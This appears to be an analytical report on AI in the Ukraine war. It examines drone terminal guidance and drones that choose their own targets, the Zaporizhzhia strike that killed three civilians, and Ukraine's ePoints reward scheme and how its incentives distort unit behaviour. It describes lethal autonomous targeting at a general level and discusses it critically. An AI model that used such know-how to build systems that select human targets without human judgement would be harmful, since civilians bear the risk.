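The technology spread further in 2026. A Russian trade digest, ЦАМТО's *Американская компания Perennial Autonomy поставляет ВСУ БЛА Bumblebee V1*, reported in May that Ukraine had received tens of thousands of Bumblebees alone. In August, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones could lock onto a target and finish the attack. According to Інше ТВ's *Розумна зброя* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry said the same month that its forces were using more than 70 kinds of system with AI or machine vision, and that it wanted both on every drone at the front.

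Terminal guidance was therefore an ordinary feature by late 2026, though far from universal, since the ministry was still aiming for 100%. The count of 70 covers models, some of which may exist in small numbers. There seems to be no public figure for the share of drones that have the feature or the share of attacks in which it makes a difference.

### What the person still decides

The human choice can shrink from a particular object to a kind of object within an area, and then to the area alone.

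| What the person chooses | What the software chooses | What people give up |
|---|---|---|
| One object | The path to it | The last look, and the chance to call off the attack once the link drops |
| A kind of object within an area | Which object of that kind to hit | Any judgement about that particular object and who is near it |
| An area | What to hit, out of everything it can recognise | The decision about what is worth attacking in that place |

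The Pentagon classes a drone sent to attack one marked object as semi-autonomous, and a drone that selects its own target as fully autonomous. Treaty talks are mostly about fully autonomous weapons.

The pilot of a manually flown drone can turn away at the last second if a child runs into view or a soldier raises his hands. With terminal guidance, the pilot can still do this while the link holds. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on from one kilometre away flies for 40 seconds before it hits. If the link drops early in that time, nobody can stop the attack, even if people walk into the area. A manually flown drone that loses its link usually crashes, though it can still kill someone.

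Engineers can keep a person able to call off an attack by making the drone abort when it loses contact. The Latvian company Origin Robotics does this with Blaze, a drone that hunts other drones. A person confirms each attack, and Blaze destroys itself if the link breaks, according to UNIAN. Blaze can work this way because its makers added autonomy to reduce the number of staff needed. A drone built to beat jamming has to continue its attack after losing contact, when nobody can call it off.

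When a person chooses only a kind of object, the risk depends heavily on the kind. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul* reports that the Ukrainian company X-Drone makes software that lets drones search for fixed targets, such as an oil tank, and hit them without a pilot. An oil tank is easy to recognise and doesn't move, but the software cannot identify who is standing next to it. A lorry is harder because armies and farmers use the same kinds. The risk is greatest when the targets are people. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian software could tell a tank from a human, but that nobody had solved the problem of telling a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one.

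The choice of location can make up for some of this, because almost anything shaped like a bomber on a bomber base is a military target. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones in lorries to the edges of Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. It said that some of the drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected a target.

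In a test reported in September 2026, a Swedish drone picked and struck a target by itself after people gave it only an area on a map (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). People had still decided what the drone could attack, because they chose the examples its software learned from. But they may have done so months earlier, without knowing where the drone would be used.

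The farther a drone flies, the older the human decision to attack is when it strikes. A drone that flies 200 kilometres at 90 kilometres an hour arrives more than two hours after launch. By then, a convoy may have left a lay-by and refugees may have stopped there. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* used that distance as his example of the limits of autonomy, since an error on the way could make the drone a threat to civilians or its own side. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, Amy McAuliffe (2026), a specialist in weapons technology, warns that the pressure to field more of these drones could push aside human decisions about proportionate force and harm to civilians.

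### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone that looked like a model aeroplane flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It failed to get round a building beside the station, hit the wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run away, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

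Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage concluded that no pilot was flying the drone. According to their reconstruction, Russian operators had programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to choose the exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

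The Molniya drones the investigators examined carried cameras but no antennas for a control link. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). The wreckage contained small computers made by Nvidia, the American chip company. The data on the computer from the attack was not encrypted. The investigators said they found pictures of the terrain, which the drone used to stay on course, and code that showed which objects its makers had trained it to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

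The strongest evidence that the drone picks its own targets is its code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. A missing antenna doesn't prove this, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, because a drone without one could be following a programmed route to fixed coordinates. That would also explain the radio silence. The computer proves little by itself, since a drone can use one just to navigate.

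Outsiders have confirmed part of the story. Officials showed Times reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer in the reporters' photographs was its product. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukraine had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a computer but no antenna, before the attack. Russia was probably testing drones in Zaporizhzhia that choose their final target. This drone was probably one of them, but the public has to rely on Ukraine's account for that.

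The claim that the drone chose the propane tanks is inferred from its code, because the drone hit a wall. No one seems to know whether the software had already picked a target when the drone crashed. If it had not, the three people died because of a steering failure, which could also have happened with a drone flying to fixed coordinates. Bondar told the Times that this "would be" the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system, but The Insider left out the "would be" in its account.

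Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the deaths as probably the first that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. But a person still sent the drone to a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials say Russia has aimed its experimental drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks as well as at recruitment offices. More accurate software wouldn't have changed the choice of target, and the drone might have killed more people if it had found its way round the building and hit a full propane tank.

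### Russia's V2U

Russia may have been using drones that choose their own targets for more than a year before the strike. Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, which identifies and selects targets by itself, on the Pokrovsk front in October 2025, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War had described a very similar drone without naming it. A Ukrainian expert saw six of them flying together on 18 May, their wings coloured differently so they could recognise one another. They reportedly had a range of up to 80 kilometres and needed no operator to approve the final strike.

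Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, or 900 to 1,500 a month, in groups of two to six. If even a small share worked as described, some had probably killed people well before July 2026. Zaporizhzhia may be only the first case investigators could document, because it happened in a city with a forensic team at hand and intact drones to compare.

Others doubted that such weapons existed at all. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew that conclusion from more than a dozen interviews. The disagreement is partly about what counts as such a weapon. Euromaidan Press meant a single drone that navigates, detects, selects and strikes without a pilot. People in the industry may not count a drone that does this badly, even though it is still dangerous to anyone below.

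### One operator, many drones

Software that flies a drone also frees the pilot to control others. The Ukrainian company Sine Engineering sells Pasika, a system that lets one operator manage dozens of drones at once, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*. In October 2026, РБК-Україна's *Рої дронів та "розумна" навігація* reported that operators were gradually moving from steering one drone to giving a task to a whole group, with software that can divide the routes and roles among the drones.

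An operator managing dozens of drones can attack with one while most of the others hover or fly to a waiting area. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his company was not aiming for full autonomy. He pointed out that Tesla had spent ten years and enormous sums on self-driving cars without making one that people could be sure of.

An operator may not have enough time to check every target when several drones need a decision at once. Suppose an operator has 30 drones in the air and takes 20 seconds to check each possible target. Thirty checks spread over an hour take ten minutes in total, but if ten drones find something in the same minute, the operator has only six seconds for each. A force can make the drones wait, at the risk that the target escapes or the drone is shot down. It can also let them attack unless the operator objects, which is called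 having a human "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

Automating the last part of an attack is easiest to accept for interceptor drones, because the target has no crew and may be on its way to a block of flats. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that one company had automated 95% of an interceptor's attack, so that a person picks the enemy drone and orders the attack, and the software handles the rest. Most of the worries about judging who is a civilian don't apply, but falling debris can still hurt people, and a confused system could attack a friendly aircraft.

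### Why Ukrainians want more of it

Drone pilots are among the most hunted soldiers in this war, and the target at Borysivka was a drone team. Every failed attempt gives the enemy another chance to find the pilot, so a drone that hits on the first or second try protects its crew. CSIS found broad agreement among Ukrainian officers and manufacturers that machines should replace soldiers in direct combat, and described this as an existential necessity. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, made the same argument ("It's about our survival") in the Associated Press' *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*.

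The Kyiv Independent puts Russia's advantage in manpower at about three to one. Ukraine can't recruit enough soldiers to close that gap, and it can't spend months training every pilot. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. If a unit needs 140 drones instead of 500 to score a hundred hits, it also has fewer to buy, carry to the front and launch under fire.

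Kramer reports that some experts go further and argue that weapons should be required to have such software, because a shell or an unguided bomb can't detect what it is about to hit. The comparison is fair when a person has marked the target, because a guided drone will usually do less damage to people and buildings nearby than a salvo of artillery. It is weaker for a drone that searches an area, because a shell that misses lands somewhere near its aim point, while a drone that misidentifies its target can fly away from an empty field and hit a bus.

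The argument from necessity also supports some kinds of autonomy better than others. Ukraine can also counter jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jammers can't affect them, and the pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until the end. Both armies built up these drones in 2024 and 2025, while terminal guidance was still unreliable. But each drone still needs its own pilot, so the cable doesn't help a small army control more of them. Terminal guidance helps only a little, because somebody still has to find and mark every target. Letting software choose the targets reduces the number of people needed much more, but it also means that people no longer judge the targets.

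Ukraine has begun to test drones that select their own targets. In 2025, the Kyiv Independent wrote that there was no chance Ukraine would soon allow this for its long-range drones, because they spend so much time over Russian cities. In July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous systems against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He said the tests had killed no civilians. Fuel depots are a cautious choice of first target because they are large, fixed and change little in appearance over the years. The soldiers and vehicles that Ukraine most needs to stop at the front are much harder to distinguish from other people and vehicles.

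## How Ukraine's points-for-hits system works and what it rewards

Since August 2024, Ukraine's government has used drone videos to decide which units get extra equipment, under a programme officially called Army of Drones Bonus. An attack drone films its target until the drone explodes, whether a pilot or a program steers it. Units submit the videos as proof of what they hit and earn ePoints, which belong to the unit and can be spent only on equipment, such as drones, ground robots and jamming gear. Russia also rewards its troops, but with money, such as $2,400 for destroying a helicopter, according to the New York Times report *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (Barker, 2025).

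### One claim, from strike to delivery

In April 2026, a drone from the Spartan Brigade, an assault unit in Ukraine's National Guard, dived at a Russian soldier in a field in eastern Ukraine. Its camera showed him throwing up his hands and starting to run before the picture cut out. An FPV drone blows itself up in the attack, so a second drone filmed the result, showing his body lying still and zooming in on his face. The brigade submitted both videos because a claim for points needs at least two, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*. The newspaper could not independently verify the footage.

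Units upload their videos to DELTA, the shared battlefield map. Analysts in a Kyiv office building check each claim, decide which unit deserves the credit and label the result "hit" or "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points. In July 2025 they were reviewing thousands of hits a day, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The analysts work for Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, which also devised the competition and runs the online shop. The agency that judges the claims therefore has an interest in the scheme's success.

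The man in the field appeared to be an infantryman, worth 12 points. Points go into the unit's account and count towards a ranking. Units earned 914,101 points in May 2026, according to Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*. The special operations centre of Ukraine's security service came first with 101,074, and the drone brigade Birds of the Magyar came second with 66,718. More than 400 units take part, and these two earned 18% of the points.

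The unit then shops on Brave1 Market, a website that officials compare to Amazon. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, gave some prices in June 2025: 1.3 points for a basic attack drone, 4.5 for one with a thermal camera and 43 for a Vampire, a heavy drone that carries up to 15 kilograms of explosives. At those prices, 12 points buy nine basic drones. The unit orders directly from the manufacturer, and the state pays and arranges delivery, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. Goods in stock arrive in about eight days, according to Mukhina (2026), in *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store?*

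By November 2026, National Guard units had collected 1.7 million points, worth $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). A point is therefore worth about $115, and killing an infantryman earns a unit about $1,400 of equipment.

### What each target has been worth

Ukraine keeps the official table of points secret and changes it often. The known values come from officials and soldiers, and each is reliable only for the date it was reported.

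| Result | Points | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 2 | August 2024 |
| Soldier killed | 6 | October 2024 |
| Soldier killed | 12 | October 2025 |
| Soldier wounded | 8 | October 2025 |
| Drone pilot killed | 25 | October 2025 |
| Drone pilot wounded | 15 | October 2025 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 | October 2025 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | July 2025 to mid-2026 |
| Tank damaged | 20 | July 2025 to mid-2026 |
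| Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | July 2025 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 70 | October 2025 |

A prisoner is worth ten times as many points as a dead soldier because Ukraine can exchange him for one of its own, an analyst told the BBC.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in August 2025 that a tank's value had fallen to eight points. Brave1 gave a value of 40 a month earlier and again in mid-2026, so the lower figure was probably either a mistake or short-lived.

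Sources also disagree about when the reward for killing an infantryman rose from 6 points to 12. Barker dates the change to May 2025, but Brave1 told the BBC in July that the value was 6. Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, dates the doubling to September 2025, which fits the other evidence better. After the change, a tank was worth a little over three infantrymen instead of almost seven, although its own value had stayed the same.

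On 1 April 2026, the defence minister said that killing a drone pilot now earned twice as many points as killing an infantryman, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Minister* (2026). This may have been a smaller change than it seemed, because the ratio was already 25 to 12 under the October values.

### What the totals count

By Ukraine's count, its drones made about 105,800 hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026) that nearly 95% of the units that fly drones had joined the scheme by April. Brave1 Market had delivered more than 774,000 pieces of equipment by November. No outside body has checked these figures.

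According to the April announcement, units had also ordered equipment worth 14 billion hryvnias since January. That is about $319 million, or roughly $1,800 for each of the 181,000 items delivered. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026) mistakenly converted the total to about $319,000, which would be less than $2 an item.

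A "hit" means the drone struck its target, which may have survived. On one day in October 2026, the Unmanned Systems Forces hit 619 Russian soldiers and killed 288 of them, according to UA.News' *Unmanned aerial systems struck more than 2,000 targets in a day* (2026). The same outlet's *One target down every 41 seconds* (2026) describes all 16,796 soldiers the force hit that month as killed. If that day's ratio held for the whole month, about 7,800 of them would have died.

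Most of the growth in hits during 2026 also came from targets other than soldiers. Drones killed or wounded 29,572 Russian soldiers in January and 32,739 in September, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the Defense Forces have struck 302,000* (2026). That is a rise of 11%, while total monthly hits more than doubled between January and October. Soldiers made up 28% of hits in January and about 13% in October, if the pace of the first 25 days of October held to the end of the month.

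Russian drones probably account for part of the difference. Ukraine's drone hits in 2025 included about 32,000 of them, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026). Ukraine counted 408,000 shot down in less than ten months of 2026, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have shot down* (2026). The 2026 count may include drones that gunners brought down, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. Shooting down a reconnaissance drone can save a whole crew, but anyone who treats the totals as a measure of Russian casualties will badly overestimate how fast casualties rose.

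### Goodhart's law in one calculation

Ukraine can't easily measure how much each drone crew helps to hold the front, so it awards points for results an analyst can see on video. This exposes the scheme to Goodhart's law, because crews can raise their scores without helping the defence. 250bpm's *The Ukraine War and the Kill Market*, a sympathetic essay about the scheme, argues that any army has to use a substitute measure like this, because no unit's score can include the war's political aims.

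Suppose a crew cares only about points and has a limited number of drones. It will compare targets by their average return, the chance of success multiplied by the points. The success rates below are invented, as is the point value of the radio relay, a device that extends the range of Russian drones.

| Target | Chance of success per drone | Points | Average points per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantryman, old value | 0.7 | 6 | 4.2 |
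| Infantryman, new value | 0.7 | 12 | 8.4 |
| Tank | 0.15 | 40 | 6 |
| Radio relay | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The crew switches from hunting tanks to hunting infantry once an infantryman is worth about 8.6 points. The increase from the old value to the new one crosses that threshold, so the crew changes targets even though the tank has not changed and may be as dangerous as before.

The crew ignores the relay in both cases, even if destroying it would ground 20 Russian drones for a day. The relay would have to be worth about 17 points to compete with infantry at the new value.

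A crew that chased points would also be fighting well if the points matched each target's worth to the defence, but that worth depends on where the target is and what else is happening. A lorry carrying the last ammunition for an assault matters far more than an empty one, yet a national table gives both the same points. Real crews also have orders and some idea of what troops in nearby trenches need, so they won't behave exactly like the crew in this example.

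### What happened when the weights changed

Ukrainian drones killed or seriously wounded about 240,000 Russian soldiers in 2025, an average of 20,000 a month. In the first nine months of 2026, after the points award doubled, the monthly average was about 30,400. Mykhailo Fedorov, who helped devise the scheme as digital minister and was defence minister in the first half of 2026, attributed a record in March to the higher award.

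Much of this 50% rise could have happened without the points. The Washington Post notes that Russian losses tend to climb in autumn and winter, when bare trees give soldiers less cover. The Unmanned Systems Forces hit 53% more soldiers in October 2026 than in August, although Ukraine does not seem to have raised the infantry award in between. Reported figures have also fallen, from the 35,000 Russian soldiers President Zelensky said were put out of action in December 2025 (President of Ukraine, 2026) to a drone figure of 26,204 in February.

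The award's effect is even harder to separate from that of Russian tactics. By 2025 Russia had pulled many vehicles back from the front and was sending men forward in groups of one to three, on foot or on motorcycles. This gave drone crews more infantry to attack and also led Ukraine to raise the award for hitting them. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, said the change "was dictated by the battlefield itself". Hits on infantry and the points for them would therefore have risen together even if no crew had cared about its score. Ukraine could measure the effect by raising an award in some sectors a month before the others, but it has not published such a test.

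There is more direct evidence that the scheme changes what units do. Soldiers told Barker that some infantry units without full drone teams had created them to earn points. Dmytro Zhluktenko, the former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons, said the system was "absolutely" leading soldiers to choose different targets, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026).

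Ukraine also began to award points for work that destroys nothing. In August 2025 a user who described himself as a soldier complained online that reconnaissance crews earned no points, although everyone depended on them to find targets. By October, units could earn points for detecting Russian equipment and for using ground robots to carry supplies or rescue the wounded. Al-Majdalani reports that evacuating a wounded soldier by robot earns more than hitting an infantry position. In March 2026 the ministry extended the system to snipers, helicopter crews and the mobile teams that shoot at Shahed attack drones, and added a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Updated e-Points system*). There seem to be no public figures on how many more wounded soldiers robots have evacuated as a result.

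Units can also earn points for destroying a target with AI guidance. The government is thus paying them to adopt terminal guidance.

The higher award for infantry may have reduced strikes farther behind the front. In early 2026 Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a company in Ukraine's 59th Brigade, argued that the points had drawn drone crews to infantry on the front line while Ukraine neglected the vehicles, launch sites and communications 20 to 40 kilometres behind it. Gusiev's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering* reports the replies. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a reconnaissance officer from the same brigade, agreed that crews should strike deeper but blamed Russian jamming, which blocked the two frequencies that most Ukrainian drones used for video. Brovdi answered that the army corps his units supported all asked for strikes on infantry.

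Brovdi's own figures show that infantry made up 39% of his force's targets instead of the planned 30%, and that the average target was only 1.44 kilometres away. Crews chasing points would produce that pattern, but so would crews obeying corps commanders who had Russian soldiers in front of them.

By October 2026, soldiers' share of the targets the force hit had fallen to 26%. The ministry had planned since January to make points depend on distance. In June, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Business Insider that the points were encouraging units to attack barracks, rear-area infrastructure and lorries more than 100 kilometres from the front. She considered the points one of several causes, along with new drones and better strike planning. A rise in the number of Russian drones shot down would also reduce soldiers' share, even if no crew attacked targets farther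 from the front.

On 4 December 2026, the ministry announced that short-range air-defence units would earn five times as many points for a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone as for a slower, propeller-driven Shahed. A crew seeking only points now earns more by targeting jets if its chance of hitting one is more than a fifth of its chance of hitting a Shahed. That is sensible as long as other crews still stop the slower drones, which also kill people.

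Ukraine was already shooting down a growing share of jet drones before this award was announced. The share was about 55% in September and 77.4% in the last full week before the announcement, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. On 6 December, the commander-in-chief put the rate at 80% or more and said that F-16 fighters accounted for 40% of the jet drones downed (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, 2026). The award doesn't cover fighter pilots.

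### False claims, double strikes and unpaid work

A unit can raise its score by changing what it attacks or what it reports. The best-documented case of false reporting dates from December 2024, when one brigade claimed the most destroyed targets in the country and its neighbours objected. Butusov (2025), in *Destruction rating*, found that the brigade had counted some dead soldiers several times, listed eight men as killed when the video showed otherwise, and listed an undamaged armoured vehicle as destroyed. The analysts in Kyiv missed this during a reorganisation that left it unclear who was in charge of them. They later deducted 300 points, the score for 50 infantrymen at the time, and let neighbouring units check each other's reports. Butusov still thought the brigade had fought outstandingly well.

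The problem persisted in 2026. Brovdi said in April the checkers rejected 40% of the targets some units submitted, according to dev.ua's *There are units in which out of 100 targets submitted*. He did not say how many units, and checkers can reject an honest claim because the video is poor. He has since placed auditors at command posts to examine claims before they go to Kyiv.

Brovdi also estimated that about 20% of real hits are not counted, for example when a drone brings down a building with soldiers inside and nobody can film the bodies. The totals can be too low as well as too high. The rule requiring video gives crews a reason to prefer a man in an open field to one in a cellar, and to keep a second drone circling over a dead soldier when it could be looking for the next threat.

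Larger claims of fraud need more caution. Russian channels have spread a fake journalistic investigation alleging that Ukrainian soldiers upload old or AI-generated strike videos to DELTA, according to Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation alleging “corruption*. Butusov and Brovdi describe much more limited problems, and they are more credible because both support video verification and had little reason to discredit it.

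The evidence that crews waste drones on the same target is weaker. One soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits and would deliberately attack a vehicle that was already disabled. Some of these second strikes make military sense, since Russia can recover and repair a damaged tank. One online commenter quoted in dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard* wrote that everyone flew at a target as soon as a scout found it, and that friendly drones had sometimes collided and exploded. Other commenters said that units now shared less information. Nobody has verified these comments or counted the drones lost.

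Disputes over credit are easier to confirm. A drone commander with the call sign Stun told Barker that units argued in chat groups over who had hit a vehicle first. Butusov also warned that showing units each other's results encouraged them to compete for targets, and he proposed ranking units that defend one area separately from units that move along the front.

Holding ground is hard to score. In November 2025 Vitaliy Deynega, the founder of a large Ukrainian military charity, asked why Ukraine was still losing towns if its crews were so efficient. He pointed out that nobody earned points for keeping the Russians from going around the besieged city of Pokrovsk, and said that the points table was determining priorities in place of commanders (dev.ua, *With the weight of ePoints*). His argument about the incentive is strong, but losing a town doesn't show that the points caused the loss.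 Russia had more men, and Ukraine might have lost the town sooner without the scheme.

Crews also attack useful targets that earn no points, which a crew that cared only about its score would not do. A pilot with the call sign Red told Barker that another team beat his to an armoured vehicle, so his team used its drone on the log raft the vehicle was towing, which the Russians could have used to cross a river. "But unfortunately, no points for rafts," he said.

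Other dangers remain predictions. Al-Majdalani expects crews to accept riskier missions and send several drones at one target to climb the ranking. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), by two American military lawyers, raises the possibility of a unit attacking on incomplete intelligence to earn equipment, or withholding questionable videos. Neither work documents a case. Analysts in Kyiv would find it hard to notice that videos had been withheld, because they can only judge the ones they receive.

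### The case for the points

The designers' best defence of the system is that video helps keep reporting honest. An army that rewards success has to decide who succeeded, and without video it relies on units' own accounts. Butusov argues that verified results matter mainly because commanders need them to improve their operations. The scandal over the brigade partly supports him, since neighbours caught the false claims and the checks became stricter. Under a system of written reports, the brigade might have kept its place. But rewards also give units a motive to cheat, so the scheme can increase cheating even as it improves checking.

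Soldiers mention faster supply more than any other benefit. Zhluktenko called the points "like a lifeline for us" because his unit could buy the drone its operators knew, instead of whatever the ministry sent. A soldier from the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade told the BBC that they helped his unit replace what it lost. In 2025 some commanders complained that new drones arrived too slowly. By 2026 delivery took about 10 days on average, and manufacturers could get up to 70% of the price in advance, according to Censor.NET's *Army of Drones.Bonus*.

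The government also learns which products work from the choices of hundreds of units. This information is useful but biased. If the best crews buy a certain drone, its results will look good partly because of their skill, as with the early terminal-guidance modules.

Giving more drones to successful units makes sense when skill is the scarce resource. A crew that hits with half its drones gets five times as many hits from the same delivery as one that hits with a tenth. But the same rule can leave a unit short of drones if it scores badly because it holds a difficult sector or lacks good drones. Ordinary supplies from the state soften this effect. Hrytseniuk says the ministry also uses the rankings to find weak units and help them improve.

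Deynega compared the scheme to a financial pyramid, because the government may not be able to supply all the drones that units earn. For example, the invented crew in the calculation above spends 1.3 points on a drone and gets back 8.4 on average, enough for six more. If many units earned points at that rate, the ministry would have to find more money, raise prices or cut awards. Units placed orders worth $1 billion in the market's first year, according to the ministry, and so far the government appears to have kept up.

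Soldiers disagree about how well the points motivate troops. One from the 22nd Mechanised Brigade said his exhausted comrades found the rewards "a decent motivation". Another, with the call sign Snake, said points would not stop people from deserting. Stun called the system "a brutal game" but said his team went where it was needed and did not chase points.

Ukraine can respond to Goodhart's law by changing the point values. When a target becomes more important, the ministry can raise its value and reach hundreds of units at once, as it has just done with jet drones. Ordinary orders take longer to reach everyone and may not come with the equipment to carry them out. The ministry has also fixed some gaps, including the lack of points for reconnaissance. Adjustment works best when someone notices the neglected task soon and an analyst can confirm on video that a crew has done it. The ministry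 can raise the value of a relay next month, but it's much less clear what video would prove that a unit had prevented an attack.

### From strike video to recognition software

The videos also feed the DELTA team's archive of labelled battlefield images, which developers can use to train recognition software through a platform called Avengers Labs. In August 2026 Ukraine agreed to give British companies access. Averre reports that 92 companies applied for access and 12 received it. Denmark's military AI centre received access on 18 November.

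Ukraine can trade its combat images for weapons and support. Its allies could not easily produce such images themselves, because a test range can supply pictures of intact tanks on a clear day but hardly millions of images from combat.

The points system probably adds to the archive's bias towards targets that crews chose to attack. When Ukraine doubled the points for infantry, it gave crews a reason to film more infantry. A relay worth two points will appear in fewer strike videos, so software trained on those videos may be worse at recognising relays, and crews that rely on it may then find even fewer. Developers can correct for this by adding ordinary surveillance footage and labelling the objects that crews passed over.

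False claims could also end up in the training data. An undamaged vehicle labeled "destroyed" would train a program to misjudge damage, although a few errors among millions of images would do little harm. A bigger concern for Britain and Denmark is that their forces may fight outside Ukraine. Software trained on images of Ukrainian fields could do badly in a northern forest or a crowded port, as Maven's programs did in the Philippines.

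## Strike counts, war games and the difference between efficiency and victory

Ukraine's defence ministry can change how many points a destroyed tank is worth within days, but it takes much longer to learn whether destroying more tanks or killing more soldiers will end the war. The same uncertainty applies to any software that multiplies strikes, because a force can become far better at hitting targets without getting closer to its war aims.

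### What an optimiser needs

An optimiser is a program that searches for the choice with the highest score. It needs a numerical goal, a list of possible moves and their effects, and fixed rules. Go meets all these conditions, so every practice game prepares a program for a real one. Jules Hurst gives this explanation for the success of game-playing programs in *The Autonomy Papers 2025*, a collection from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He warns that such programs make serious errors when conditions vary more than they did in training.

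Some jobs in war resemble a game. Suppose an air force has 40 missiles and 60 targets, and knows the chance that each missile will destroy each target. A program can find the best pairing in moments, and will usually do better than a tired officer using a spreadsheet. But a person still has to decide how much each target is worth, and the program's calculation can't show whether destroying the most valuable 40 would make the enemy give in.

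The goal is the hardest part to put into numbers, because governments fight for political ends and often disagree about them. According to Shuker and Milburn (2026) in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, Israel fought the war with Iran to destroy Hezbollah and end Iran's nuclear programme, while Washington concentrated on Iran's armed forces and its support for allied groups. They add that Washington's aims shifted during the war. A program that maximised the number of missile launchers destroyed would have served part of each country's aims but could not have settled their differences.

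The list of moves is also never complete, because the enemy is looking for one that nobody has listed. The rules change too. Theo Lipsky, another contributor to the West Point collection, recalls Tolstoy's Napoleon, who complains in Russia that his opponents are breaking the rules of war, "as if there were any rules for killing people".

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, defined war as "an act of force to compel our enemy to do our will". By this definition, success depends on the enemy deciding to give in, and the enemy may refuse even after losing everything the attacker can count. Clausewitz also described war as a mixture of passion, chance and political purpose. Software can help a commander estimate some of the chances, such as the odds of clear weather, but there is much less data for predicting how long an angry population will put up with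 bombing.

Peter Layton argues in a RUSI commentary that software may push armies towards attrition, the slow wearing down of the enemy's men and equipment, because staff can count losses but can't easily count the panic that a surprise attack causes. He notes that Israel struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days in Gaza and was still slowly grinding Hamas down more than 14 months later. He suggests that the spread of DELTA may have contributed to the static fighting in Ukraine in 2023, but calls this "unprovable". Minefields and drones can explain much of the stalemate without DELTA.

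### The body count in Vietnam

The best-known attempt to run a war by numbers, in Vietnam, long predates this software. American commanders there had no front line whose movement could show progress, so they counted enemy dead. General William Westmoreland, who led the American forces until 1968, hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the communists would lose men faster than they could replace them. The logic was reasonable, because an army that can't replace its losses shrinks.

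The count was much less reasonable. Officers' careers depended on it, and few people could check it. Units guessed at deaths from blood trails, counted bodies twice and reported dead civilians as fighters. During Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, which began in December 1968, an American division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured fewer than 750 weapons. An internal Army report later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead may have been civilians. For *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed generals who had served in Vietnam, and only 2% considered the body count a valid measure of progress.

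Even an honest count would have been a poor guide. The communists started most of the firefights, so they could lower their losses by fighting less, and roughly 200,000 North Vietnamese men reached military age each year. In November 1967 Westmoreland said publicly that the end was coming into view. Two months later, the communists attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. They lost tens of thousands of men, so by body count the offensive was an American victory. But it shocked Americans who had heard that the enemy was nearly beaten, and helped turn them against the war. About 350 American service members died in one week of the offensive, according to RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026), and the body count did not measure how many such weeks the American public would accept.

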